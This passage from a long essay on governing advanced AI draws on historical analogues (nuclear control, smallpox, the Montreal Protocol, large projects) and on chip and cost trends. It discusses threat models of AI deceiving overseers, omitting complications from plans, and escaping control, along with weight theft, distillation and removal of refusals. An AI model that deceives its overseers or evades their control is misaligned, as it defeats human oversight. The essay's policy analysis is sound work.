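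Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome, because one large shock could have changed it. They mention a historian who speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The same caution applies to successes. The 1966 smallpox budget passed with two votes to spare, and if three delegates had voted differently, people might now cite smallpox alongside malaria as an example of overreach.

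Governments later made some progress on the same problem with a weaker plan, setting up the IAEA in 1957 to inspect nuclear material that countries continued to own. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) draws the tentative lesson for AI that partial and targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The multinational AGI consortium that some researchers propose would be roughly the kind of monopoly that governments failed to create in 1946.

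### Plans that are clear only from a distance

The political scientist James Scott collected failures of another kind in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He uses "legible" differently, to describe a society or landscape that officials have simplified until they can read it from an office.

His opening example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony replaced mixed woodland with even rows of one species, often Norway spruce, so that they could calculate the timber in advance. The first planting grew very well, but the second did much worse, a failure that took about a century to become obvious. The foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil fertile.

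Between 1973 and 1976, Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages, where officials expected to provide schools and clinics and modernise farming. Many farmers ended up on land they did not know, where much of what they had learned about their old fields was useless.

Scott does not claim that every plan officials can understand will fail. He argues that the worst disasters also required great confidence in scientific planning, a government willing to use force, and people too weak to resist it. But a plan can be easy to understand because the planners left out whatever would have complicated it, as the malaria committee did when it ruled out local variation. If overseers demand a simple explanation from an AI, it might leave out complications too, even if nobody intends to deceive them. They could partly protect themselves by asking people who will live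 with the plan what it leaves out.

Scott also selected his cases, choosing ones that had gone wrong, so neither his book nor the four projects can show how often such plans succeed.

### Would more understanding have stopped good projects?

The economist Albert Hirschman suspected that overseers can understand too much. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he argued that planners underestimate both how hard a project will be and how well they can solve problems. As a result, they start projects they would never have begun if they had known the difficulties, then rescue them by solving the problems that come up, a pattern he called the Hiding Hand.

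Hirschman's main example was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners chose the site for the nearby bamboo, but soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers found other supplies and the mill survived. The Manhattan Project fits the pattern too, since it cost five times the estimate Bush gave Roosevelt in 1942. If Hirschman is right, overseers who insist on understanding an AI plan's difficulties will turn down some plans that would have worked.

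Hirschman had studied 11 projects. In *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance*, Flyvbjerg tested the idea on 2,062, including dams, railways, roads and power plants in 104 countries. For each project, he compared the actual construction cost with the estimate from when the decision to build was made, the actual use in roughly the first year with the forecast, or both. If the Hiding Hand were typical, benefits would exceed their forecasts by more than costs exceeded their estimates.

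Flyvbjerg found the opposite of what Hirschman predicted. Costs averaged 39% above the estimates, and benefits averaged 10% below the forecasts. Dams cost nearly twice as much as planned, and railways attracted about a third fewer passengers than forecast. None of the eight project types fitted the prediction. Flyvbjerg had both cost and benefit figures for only 327 projects, but the averages for those were similar, and he reports that the unfavourable pattern was four times as common as the favourable one. He found no clear evidence that planners got better over time.

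Flyvbjerg also explains how Hirschman went wrong. Hirschman admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes, and his field notes show that many managers told him their projects had failed. The paper mill lost money throughout the 1970s. Hirschman, too, selected cases on their outcome, and his work influenced development officials for decades.

The result is less damning for large projects than it sounds, because a project can miss its forecast and still be worthwhile. If a road is expected to cost $100 million and bring $200 million in benefits, then with Flyvbjerg's average errors it costs $139 million and brings $180 million. The gain falls from $100 million to $41 million, but the road is still worth building. Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, accuses Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man and finds that the Hiding Hand prevailed in a sample of 161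 World Bank projects. The two disagree partly about what counts as success, since first-year traffic doesn't measure many of the benefits that projects are built to provide.

Flyvbjerg's evidence seems stronger for the narrower claim that planners' forecasts are usually too optimistic. Most people can follow a plan for a road or a dam, so understanding a plan evidently does not protect its overseers from optimism. Overseers would do better to check what similar projects cost and achieved than to rely on the planner's own figures, including when the planner is an AI.

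### What if there is only one try?

Nobody carried out any of the four projects as first approved.

| Project | From approval to result | Major changes of plan | What a failed attempt would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Two and a half years from final approval, nearly four from the first go-ahead | Dropped the centrifuge in 1942; changed the plutonium weapon and combined separation methods in 1944 | About $2 billion and, as it seemed then, perhaps a German bomb first |
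| Smallpox eradication | 18 years from the 1959 vote, 11 from the 1966 vote | Added surveillance in 1966; made containment the main method from about 1970 | About $300 million, and more deaths until somebody tried again |
| Montreal Protocol | Nine years to the end of CFC production in richer countries | Moved from halving CFCs to a ban in 1990; brought the dates forward in 1992; added HFCs in 2016 | Decades of further ozone loss, which a later treaty could have limited |
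| Nonproliferation regime | No end point; in force since 1970 | Added export rules in 1978 and 1992, and wider inspections in 1997 | More nuclear powers, and a greater risk of nuclear war |

In each case people could see that the plan was falling short while they still had time to change it. That raises the odds of success considerably. If each attempt has a 40% chance of working, someone who gets three independent attempts has about a 78% chance of succeeding. Even a complete record of past projects would therefore make a project that allows no second attempt look more likely to succeed than it is.

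Yudkowsky thinks AI is such a project. In item 3 of *AGI Ruin* he argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. They can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but nobody will be left to learn from a failure at that level. He adds that with unlimited retries people would probably solve the problem within a hundred years. On this point the four cases support him more than they support his opponents, because all four depended on corrections.

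The burning-atmosphere question is the closest match in the four cases to what he describes, but it was one narrow question that a few people could try to answer with a calculation. An AI plan might raise many such questions at once.

Christiano accepts that the first critical try has to succeed. But in his reply to Yudkowsky, he expects people to learn a great deal about alignment before then, from experiments and ordinary failures with weaker systems. Overseers could also avoid making any single step critical. If an AI proposed new rules for running a country's electricity grid, they could try the rules in one district, keep the old controls ready, and extend the rules only if they worked. They could refuse plans that don't allow this. For example, an AI's plan to end malaria by releasing engineered mosquitoes might be impossible to reverse once the insects had bred.

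The failed plans show how staging can go wrong. DDT did well in early trials, but those covered only a few kinds of place, and the planners assumed it would do equally well everywhere. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI in items 12 and 13, where he expects some problems, including deception, to appear only at high levels of intelligence. Stopping a project also does not always restore the earlier situation, as critics saw in 1955 when they worried about lost immunity. When the parties are rivals, each stage may leave one side exposed, as with the Baruch Plan.

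Carrying out a plan in stages does not protect overseers from the system that wrote it. Yudkowsky thinks that a system much smarter than people is probably dangerous as soon as they read what it writes. If so, the critical try comes before they have a plan to approve, and starting the plan in one district would not help. Staging is therefore a good answer for plans from systems that people can safely run and question, but a poor one for plans from the systems he describes.

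The four cases still show that a plan its overseers can follow is sometimes enough to change the world. They don't show how often this happens, and they provide very little evidence about projects that nobody gets a chance to repair.

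## Does AI spread faster than what earlier regimes controlled?

Governments could correct their smallpox, ozone and nuclear plans partly because they could count people with a visible rash, the output of a few factories, and stocks of uranium and plutonium. Some people cheated anyway, but they left physical evidence, such as the illegal CFC-11 in the air downwind of China.

An AI model is a computer file, so someone can copy it while the owner keeps the original. An inspector would therefore not find the kind of shortfall that stolen plutonium leaves in a plant's inventory.

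### How knowledge of the bomb spread

Nobody managed to contain the knowledge behind nuclear weapons either. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British minister's private secretary, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. According to Ord, Soviet officials had the British findings at about the same time as American scientists, or slightly earlier. By 1944 the head of the Soviet programme was reading batches of 3,000 pages. The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design, which two spies had each supplied.

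In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known physicists had stopped publishing, so the secrecy itself was a clue. The bombing of Hiroshima then revealed what Ord considers one of the most important secrets, that a bomb was feasible. Until then, governments had hesitated to spend heavily on something that might never work.

Six days later the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had separated uranium and made plutonium. Groves commissioned it because thousands of scientists were about to go home, and he wanted a clear line between what they could and couldn't discuss. The report left out the design of the plutonium bomb. The first printing included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which a by-product absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. The editors removed it from the second printing. Soviet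 readers compared the two versions line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem mattered.

Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough. The bombs themselves took longer to spread.

| Country | First fission bomb | Years after the US | First fusion bomb | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
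| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1953 | 1 |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

(The Soviet fusion date is generous, since the 1953 bomb got most of its power from fission.)

Spying probably saved the Soviet Union one or two years. France and China could read the Smyth Report from 1945 but still took 15 and 19 years to build a bomb, though neither was trying hard for all of that time. Separating uranium had taken about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget, and knowing how to do it did not make it cheap. The nonproliferation regime could therefore work even after a great deal of knowledge had leaked, because a country that knew how to build a bomb still had to make the fissile material.

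The United States and Britain also tried to buy up the world's uranium. By the end of the war they controlled about 90% of the high-grade ore, which slowed the Soviet programme. Their advantage could not last, because low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control.

Ord infers from the leaks that an AI laboratory as secure as Los Alamos would still have rivals close behind it, and that researchers therefore can't leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. He admits that only the Soviet Union spied this well, helped by many Western sympathisers, but he guesses that spying will remain effective.

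### Five ways for AI to spread

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Weights are more like a finished bomb than a blueprint, because anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive or can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection in a little over two hours.

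| Channel | What moves | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Papers and code that explain how to train a model | Researchers and their employers, before publication |
| Leaked or stolen weights | A copy of the finished model | The developer's own security staff |
| Open-weight release | A copy for anyone who wants one | The developer, before release |
| Training on another model's outputs | The stronger model's answers | The company that sells access to it |
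| Moving staff | Skill and judgement | Employers, courts and visa officials |

Customs officers can't inspect any of the first four, though governments can still forbid some of them by law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

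A model's weights can leak without a spy. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download.

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. The stronger model's owner sees only a customer buying answers, possibly through many accounts. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, might be an illegal distillation of two American models. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

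When staff move, they take the knowledge that is hardest to write down, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running. Soviet spies sent home about 10,000 pages, but documents can't convey much of that judgement. The movement of staff is the only way AI spreads that a border official might notice, and an employee can join a rival without leaving the country.

Publishing a model's weights has no close equivalent in the earlier cases. After publishing them, a developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can often train away its refusals, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute. Members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten a limit that proved too loose, but a developer that regrets a release can only hold back later models.

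The same openness lets people run a model privately, adapt it and study it. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The article also reports that a new, voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models does not yet cover open ones.

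### How far behind are open-weight models?

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index of capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, or six months when the open model had to have the higher score outright.

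The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, higher than the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, but lower than the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored in November. On the stricter test, Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it came out. The looser test gives a shorter gap because both scores are uncertain by several points.

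AISI measured hacking ability directly. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged in difficulty from technical novice level to that of experts with more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models of four months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated company network, using a 32-step attack that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

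The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also evaluated GLM-5.2, downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own servers, as anyone with the hardware could. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on hacking. Two months before that assessment, CAISI (2026) had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier. The newest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier on hacking.

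| Measured by | Date | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | The best since January 2023 | General | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best since January 2026 | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
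| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The true gap is probably towards the upper end of these figures or beyond it. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 matched the newer Claude Opus 4.8 at 91% on a public test of graduate-level science, but scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private testers may exaggerate it if they rent open models from services that run them badly. Leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so the index leaves those out.

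But AISI's testers say they may have slightly underestimated the open models, because they made no special effort to get the most out of them. Their simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the results don't show how either kind of model would do against a well-guarded company.

It is also unclear whether open models will keep up with closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. On a test of writing attacks against software in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 later scored 21%, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found it still significantly below the newest frontier models.

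A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them.

A lag of four to eight months is very short beside the 4 to 19 years in the table of nuclear tests, but the nuclear figures measure only how long a rival took to build its own weapon. The AI lag also depends on a developer's decision to give its model away. The leading open-weight models of 2026 mostly come from a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. If their government told them to stop publishing models, the lag for openly available models would start growing immediately, although the companies would be no further behind. Alibaba, also Chinese, already keeps some of its strongest models to itself and sells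 access to them.

### Could chips be AI's uranium?

The best argument that governments can still control AI is that they can control the chips it needs. Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues set it out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which many later proposals build on. The main ingredients of AI are data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but computing power comes from chips, which are physical, so officials can detect large collections of them, count them, and keep them from particular buyers.

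Very few companies can make the leading AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. Chip production is more concentrated than CFC production ever was. Reading a paper isn't enough to start making chips, just as reading the Smyth Report wasn't enough to start enriching uranium.

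The argument also depends on how many chips a developer needs. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer gets 40% of that for 90 days, each chip contributes

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations.

Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. That would take around 160,000 such chips, which nobody could easily hide. But it puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model from 2026, at only 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3,100 chips. Those would fit into some 390 servers in an ordinary commercial data centre. (The real totals are higher, because developers also run experiments and failed attempts.)

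A limit aimed at frontier models can therefore miss the models just behind them. Proposals often suggest close scrutiny of any training run above 10²⁵ operations, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Epoch AI's estimates put DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 just below that threshold. A threshold low enough to cover all three would be about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. It would bring many more data centres under inspection, and better training methods would soon make it too high as well.

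Chips also matter less once somebody has published a model's weights. One server with eight of the larger current chips can hold a trillion weights at one byte each, so export controls can limit how many copies a group runs at once but can hardly stop it from running one.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which provides some evidence of how well such controls work. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, most likely about 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hidden. Even the lowest estimate is more than three times the 3,100 chips in the calculation above, though the smuggled chips went to many buyers. The controls still raised costs and probably kept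 most Chinese developers short of chips.

Governments can also change their minds. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

### What would an IAEA for AI inspect?

Chips may be the closest thing AI has to fissile material, and inspectors could count them. Mauricio Baker studied three kinds of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and concluded that, with enough preparation, checking a treaty on large-scale AI training could be no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already done. Governments would first need a way to check what chips are computing without exposing commercial or military secrets. He also recommended building a partial inspection system early, so that governments could quickly complete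 it when they wanted to.

Chips are harder to inspect than plutonium without exposing secrets. Eight kilograms of plutonium is worrying wherever it is, but the same thousand chips can forecast the weather or train a dangerous model, so an inspector who only counts them learns little about how they are being used.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives the most detailed account of how to control compute, with 11 mechanisms drawn mainly from research at MIRI. A registry would follow each chip from the factory to its owner, and sellers would have to identify their buyers. Some chips would block large jobs, or would stop working unless a regulator renewed their licence. Auditors would compare the records with what data centres had done. An expert panel would lower the limit on training compute as training became more efficient, much as members of the Montreal Protocol adjust their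 limits. According to the paper, some of the mechanisms, particularly changes to the chips, are not ready to use.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, track chips, and prohibit research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. They think this would be enough if countries adopted it now, but say that new methods could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

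The political objections come from nuclear history too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) that the NPT became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the United States and China will agree on AI before they share a similar idea of stability. The review also notes that a club of countries with advanced chips would divide the world into haves and have-nots, a complaint many NPT members still make about the treaty.

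An AI inspectorate would also start late, so it would have to find out who owns the chips that companies have already sold, and it could do nothing about model weights that people have already downloaded. The IAEA similarly had to account for plutonium that new members already had, but it could test samples, as it did in North Korea.

### Would joint restraint only buy time?

In item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the leading developers can't remove the danger by agreeing not to build AGI. He expects five other actors to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first one gaining that ability. Unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere, he thinks restraint by the powerful actors will only delay the danger, because weaker ones will later be able to build AGI with a smaller share of the world's computing power.

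A simple model with invented numbers helps to test the claim. Suppose a small developer has a hundredth of the computing power it would need to build a dangerous system. Each year, better hardware multiplies its computing power by 1.5, and better methods cut the amount it needs to a third. The ratio of what it needs to what it has therefore falls 4.5-fold each year, and it catches up after ln 100 ÷ ln 4.5, or about three years.

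| Small developer's hardware each year | Reduction in what it needs each year | Years until it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 3 |
| No growth | 3-fold | 4 |
| Grows 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 8 |
| No growth | 1.2-fold | 25 |
| No growth | None | Never |

Yudkowsky's logic holds in this model, since only the last row removes the danger. But "only delays" can mean anything from three years to 25, and 25 years would give alignment researchers a great deal of time. The nonproliferation regime's delays have been worth having, even though it has never stopped anyone from learning nuclear physics.

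The model's results for chip controls are less encouraging. Freezing hardware, which inspectors could check, gains one year if methods keep improving quickly. Slowing the methods gains far more, but they spread through papers and people. The one-year estimate somewhat understates what chip controls can do. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a hardware freeze would probably slow software too.

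Restraint by the leaders would also slow everyone who depends on them. A developer can't distil a model that nobody has built, and it learns less from rivals who have stopped publishing. The lag of a few months was measured while followers had leaders to learn from, and they might move much more slowly on their own. The Soviet programme did well partly because it had an American bomb to copy. Nobody knows how much slower AI's followers would be, because the leading developers have never held back long enough to find out.

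## Can controls last while the cost of a capability keeps falling?

A developer that never steals or downloads a model can still catch up by waiting, because the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. A control that relies on high costs therefore gets weaker every year, even if nobody breaks it.

Suppose that reaching some capability costs C today, and that the cost falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs C/fᵗ. An actor with a budget of B can afford it once the cost has dropped to B, which happens after

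t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln f years.

If a capability costs $1 billion and a group has $1 million, the cost has to fall a thousandfold before the group can afford it. If f is the factor by which the cost falls each year, that takes about 6.3 years when f is 3, 3.9 years when f is 6 and 2.5 years when f is 16. A group with only $100,000 would wait another two years when f is 3, but only another ten months when f is 16, so a smaller budget delays access less than one might expect.

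Researchers usually estimate f from the amount of computing that training needs, so the formula leaves out the falling price of computing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Including that raises an f of 3 to about 4.5 and cuts the wait from 6.3 years to 4.6. The need for skilled staff lengthens the wait, because a team needs people who can make a large training run work, and their pay doesn't fall with the price of chips. The group would also have to pay for experiments, failed attempts, and running the model.

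### How fast does the cost fall?

Nobody can observe f directly, so researchers estimate how much computing went into each of many models, compare the models' test scores, and work out how much less computing the later ones needed for the same score. In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and others found that the computing needed for a given score fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. They studied only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text.

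Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They combined 38 tests into one scale and treated a model's capability as k × ln(computing) + b, where k is how much extra computing helps and b is the quality of the methods and data. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. For a fixed capability, the computing needed therefore falls each year by a factor of

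e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The answer depends heavily on k, because if extra computing helps less, better methods must explain more of the improvement. The LLaMA 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the LLaMA 3.1 models give 20. The full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) appeared the same month. For each level of capability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less computing than any earlier model. The computing needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold on an average that uses subjective weights. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

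The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI used only models from 2023 to 2025, when progress may have been faster, and included the later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason. It also tracked the most efficient models, while Ho and colleagues tracked the most capable ones. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the best methods, their estimate rose from 6 to 9.

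Good test scores can also exaggerate progress. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one reader thought 16- to 26-fold was a reasonable or slightly high estimate of the fall in the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but that it overstated the underlying progress.

Ho surveyed all of these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he suggests that guess could easily change.

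| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Years from $1 billion to $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3-fold | 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.0 |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 2.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.7 |

Ho suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, including text that stronger models wrote. In an early example of distillation, a small language model kept 97% of a larger one's abilities with 3% of the computing. Small developers can benefit from such savings, but only if someone else has built the larger model.

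New methods also seem to help large training runs more than small ones. In experiments Ho describes, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sixfold in tiny runs and 26-fold in runs 30 times as large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats past progress as having helped large runs much more. If that continues, f should shrink as a capability gets cheaper, because the runs that reach it get smaller and each new method helps them less. The waits in the table would then be too short. This is uncertain, because the experiments were far smaller than a modern training run.

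An f of about 10 seems a fair central guess for a small developer that can use other people's methods and models. Governments would be wise to plan for the cost to fall faster than that, because they can relax a control they tightened too early, but if they wait too long it may already have failed.

### Training a model and using one

News that AI is getting cheaper usually refers to the price of using a model. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this price was falling 13-fold a year. Fortune (2026) reported that American businesses were paying 68 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), down from $1.15 in March. The leading models' share of these businesses' usage had also fallen, so some of the drop may come from customers choosing cheaper models.

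These prices are a poor guide to the cost of training a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of achieving a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed only about a threefold yearly fall to better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a similar figure of 3.2, although raw prices fell 9- to 900-fold depending on the test.

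Spending more on training can make a model cheaper to use. Developers can train a model with 10 to 100 times as much computing so that it needs about a tenth as much to run. But the newest models use so much computing for each answer that the cost of running them has been rising 3- to 18-fold a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

Until someone builds a dangerous model, controls depend mainly on the cost of training it. Once its weights are circulating, the far lower cost of running it matters more. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading ones by a year or less. Barnett therefore thinks that governments should stop people from training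 dangerous models. If they fail, they would have to monitor even small clusters of chips, and no country could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

### Could the leaders use their head start?

Falling costs also help the developers who are already ahead. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that everyone, including the richest developers, gets better performance for the same money.

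If f is 10, for example, the group with $1 million can build today's billion-dollar model in three years. By then, a leader still spending $1 billion can build a model that would cost $1 trillion today. The leader will therefore usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones.

This argument assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same improvements, and that they can use only models they trained themselves. The first two assumptions probably understate the lead, because training costs at the frontier have been growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and leading companies keep many of their methods secret. The third overstates how safe the lead is, because open-weight models reach everyone within months.

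Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their head start for defence. A company whose model is the first to find flaws in software could help repair them before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. It could also run many more copies of the model than an attacker could afford. Windows on Theory points out that software companies now check their widely used products most carefully, so attackers often get in through obscure parts, which AI could also check.

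This could work for hacking if people install the repairs before attackers catch up. It is less promising for biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even with an excellent model of proteins, defenders may not find a cure for a poison that somebody designed with a slightly worse model. They want governments to watch for capabilities that favour the attacker and to be ready to restrict them before they spread.

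A lead also matters less when performance on a task has a ceiling. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program has almost no advantage. If some level of ability is enough to start a pandemic, an attacker who reaches it doesn't need to match the leader. And a head start doesn't protect against the danger Yudkowsky worries about most, that the leader's own system escapes control.

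### Falling costs before AI

Nuclear controls faced the same problem, since later countries could build bombs for far less than the Manhattan Project had cost. A post on Windows on Theory argues that the cost of a new technical advance falls exponentially, so the advance goes from impossible to inevitable. The post concludes that pauses in AI are unlikely to matter in the long run, though it also says that nobody in 1945 could take for granted that only nine countries would have nuclear weapons 75 years later.

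Centrifuges made enriching uranium much cheaper. The United States spent roughly $1.2 billion on separating uranium during World War II, or about $20 billion in today's money. Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in 1975, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya is usually thought to have paid about $100 million. It never had a working plant, and much of its equipment was still in boxes when inspectors arrived, which suggests that skilled staff were harder to get than machines.

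In October 2003, Western governments intercepted a shipload of parts on its way to Libya, which gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. In April 2004, 29 years after Khan took the designs, the UN Security Council required every country to control such exports.

Even earlier, designing a bomb had come to require little work. In the Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design with about three person-years of work. The government kept the result secret, and only a censored summary came out decades later. The result prompted no direct policy response, but it supported the approach of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which relied on inspecting nuclear material.

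Falling costs have also weakened the protection from smallpox eradication. After 1980 governments gathered the remaining virus samples into two laboratories, which made sense as long as nobody could make the virus from scratch. In January 2018 scientists at the University of Alberta published their synthesis of horsepox, a related virus that is not known to harm people. The synthesis was part of their work on a vaccine and cost about $100,000.

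The main policy response has been to check orders for synthetic DNA. The US government had asked companies to do this voluntarily since 2010, and in 2024 it told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that do. A 2025 executive order then required those rules to be revised.

In each case governments had to control something that was still scarce. Nuclear designs and machines became easier to get, so governments relied on controlling the nuclear material. Keeping smallpox in two guarded freezers no longer contains the risk, so governments are turning to the companies that make DNA. Chips are the scarce ingredient for AI now, but a developer needs fewer of them as f falls.

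Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks nuclear-style rules may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on physical equipment. He suggests modelling the rules for AI that is dangerous but easy to get on those for genetic engineering. A capability can move from the first group to the second as its cost falls, so a regime modelled on the IAEA might suit it when governments sign the agreement but suit it poorly a few years later.

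### When the substitute gets cheaper

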